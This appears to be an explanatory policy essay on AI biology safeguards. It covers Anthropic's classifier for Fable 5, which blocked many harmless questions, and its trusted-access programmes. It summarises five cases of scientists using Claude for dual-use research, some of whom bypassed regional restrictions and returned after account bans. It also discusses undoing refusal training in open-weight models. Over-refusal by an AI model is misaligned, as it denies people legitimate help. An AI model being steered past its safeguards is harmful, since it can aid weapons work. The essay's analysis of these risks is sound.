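When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. It acknowledged at the time that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, but estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

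In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model, Opus 5. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now reach Fable 5 much more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

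If Anthropic is right that the change was safe, at least 85% of the original blocks had protected nobody. That is a large loss to users, though the company could not have known in advance exactly which blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions, but it gives no figure for how many the classifier misses, so outsiders can see what users gained but can't tell how the risk changed.

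The remaining restrictions now mostly hinder professional biologists. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos and other models with more permissive biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company has also enrolled the first participants in a programme it is setting up with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. Other researchers in biology and chemistry are limited to Opus-class models for now.

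Trusted access gives the strongest help to people who can do the most with it, like the professional in the bakery example. Anthropic therefore relies on knowing who they are and where they work, rather than on their lack of ability. Such programmes also favour people who are easy to check. A professor at a well-known university can prove a legitimate need more easily than someone working at a small clinic or alone.

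### Five cases from Anthropic's investigations

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could also support a biological weapon. The company withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus | Later helped to edit accounts of the research | Blocked the original requests about a grant application |
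| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with data analysis and study design over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Helped to build a catalogue and a design system | Left the work largely unblocked |
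| Redesigning toxins by computer | Helped with several projects and progress reports | Left the work largely unblocked |

These cases give some support to the view that trained scientists matter more than novices. Because the scientists were already trained, and the bird flu group probably had samples of the virus too, a model could speed up their research immediately. The laboratory trial, by contrast, found at most a modest benefit for novices.

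Anthropic had also designed its biology classifier to stop a different group, novices trying to make known weapons, so it let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. Opus 5, which also answers when Fable 5's classifier blocks a question, wrote the grant application in the third case. Passing a question to a weaker model limits the help a scientist gets, but that help can still be substantial.

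Amodei argues that people with the ability to attack rarely want to. This is plausible for individuals, but a scientist in a state weapons programme does not need to want to kill anyone, because the state sets the goal and pays the salary. The scientist may not even know the goal. Anthropic says that the Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. If a company had asked them about their intentions, many would have given honest, reassuring answers. Vetting therefore has to cover institutions as well as individuals.

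However, five cases cannot settle which group is more dangerous. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and a novice is unlikely to become a notable case if the classifier blocks their clumsy questions. The cases also do not measure uplift. The scientist who got a grant application in an hour could presumably have written one without Claude, but more slowly. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help with the bird flu work was limited and mainly clerical.

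They also don't show that anyone was building a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), points out that all the diseases involved are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The chikungunya work had links to a military institute, but the US military studies infectious diseases too. Some of the scientists had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, perhaps for secrecy or perhaps just to use the best available tools. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

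Anthropic concluded that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology abilities, because a classifier cannot reliably identify a scientist's intent. The cases support the claim about classifiers better than the claim about trusted access, because access rules work only if the company can tell who is using the model. Several of these users reached Anthropic's models from places where the company does not offer them. After the company banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the operator was back within days.

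### Should governments start with the technology?

All four policies are attempts to control a technology, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks is the wrong place for governments to start. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she points out that since the 1980s people have predicted that one invention after another would let untrained groups make biological weapons. She argues that such fears lead to rules that hold back medicine and industry, and to expensive programmes that achieve little, including several the US government began after September 11.

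She does not claim that AI is harmless, but she wants any regulation to be based on evidence about what scientists can do with AI in their own experiments, where they get stuck and how they solve their problems. The National Academies or NIH could collect this evidence. In the meantime, she would help countries strengthen weak export controls and would add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. These measures interfere with a weapons programme whether or not it uses AI, and they don't restrict what honest users can get from a chatbot.

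Her proposals fit a programme that needs equipment, buildings and several years. They are much less useful against hackers, who have little for customs officers or inspectors to find. Good evidence also takes time to gather. Active Site's trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, but the results came out the following February, by which time companies had released newer models. A government that waits for such evidence may write better rules, but it cannot apply them to models that people have already downloaded.

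For now, American companies make most of these decisions themselves. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for detecting and publishing the five cases. But he objected that its efforts were voluntary and that no US policy required companies to assess their models for serious biological risks.

### Models that anyone can download

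Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download it, run it and change it. The developer cannot place a classifier between the model and its users, record their conversations or check who they are. It can still train the model to refuse or to give only outline answers, but users can undo that training, as O'Brien and colleagues emphasise.

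Some developers also release models that refuse very little. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved more than twice as many tasks on the company's own test even after the cuts.

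Of the four policies, only deleting material from the training data remains much of a safeguard once people can download the model. Deletion works best on specific facts, though, and Moonshot's results suggest that it leaves most of a general skill in place. A developer who thinks the main danger lies in help with troubleshooting or planning can therefore reliably withhold that help from people who download the model only by making the model less capable or not releasing it.

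Open-weight models also limit how much other companies can prevent by refusing requests. If Anthropic's model refuses to help, a user can turn to a downloadable one, so the refusal matters only while Anthropic's model is clearly better. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the leading ones by six to twelve months. That is long enough to repair many software flaws, but not to develop, test and manufacture most vaccines.
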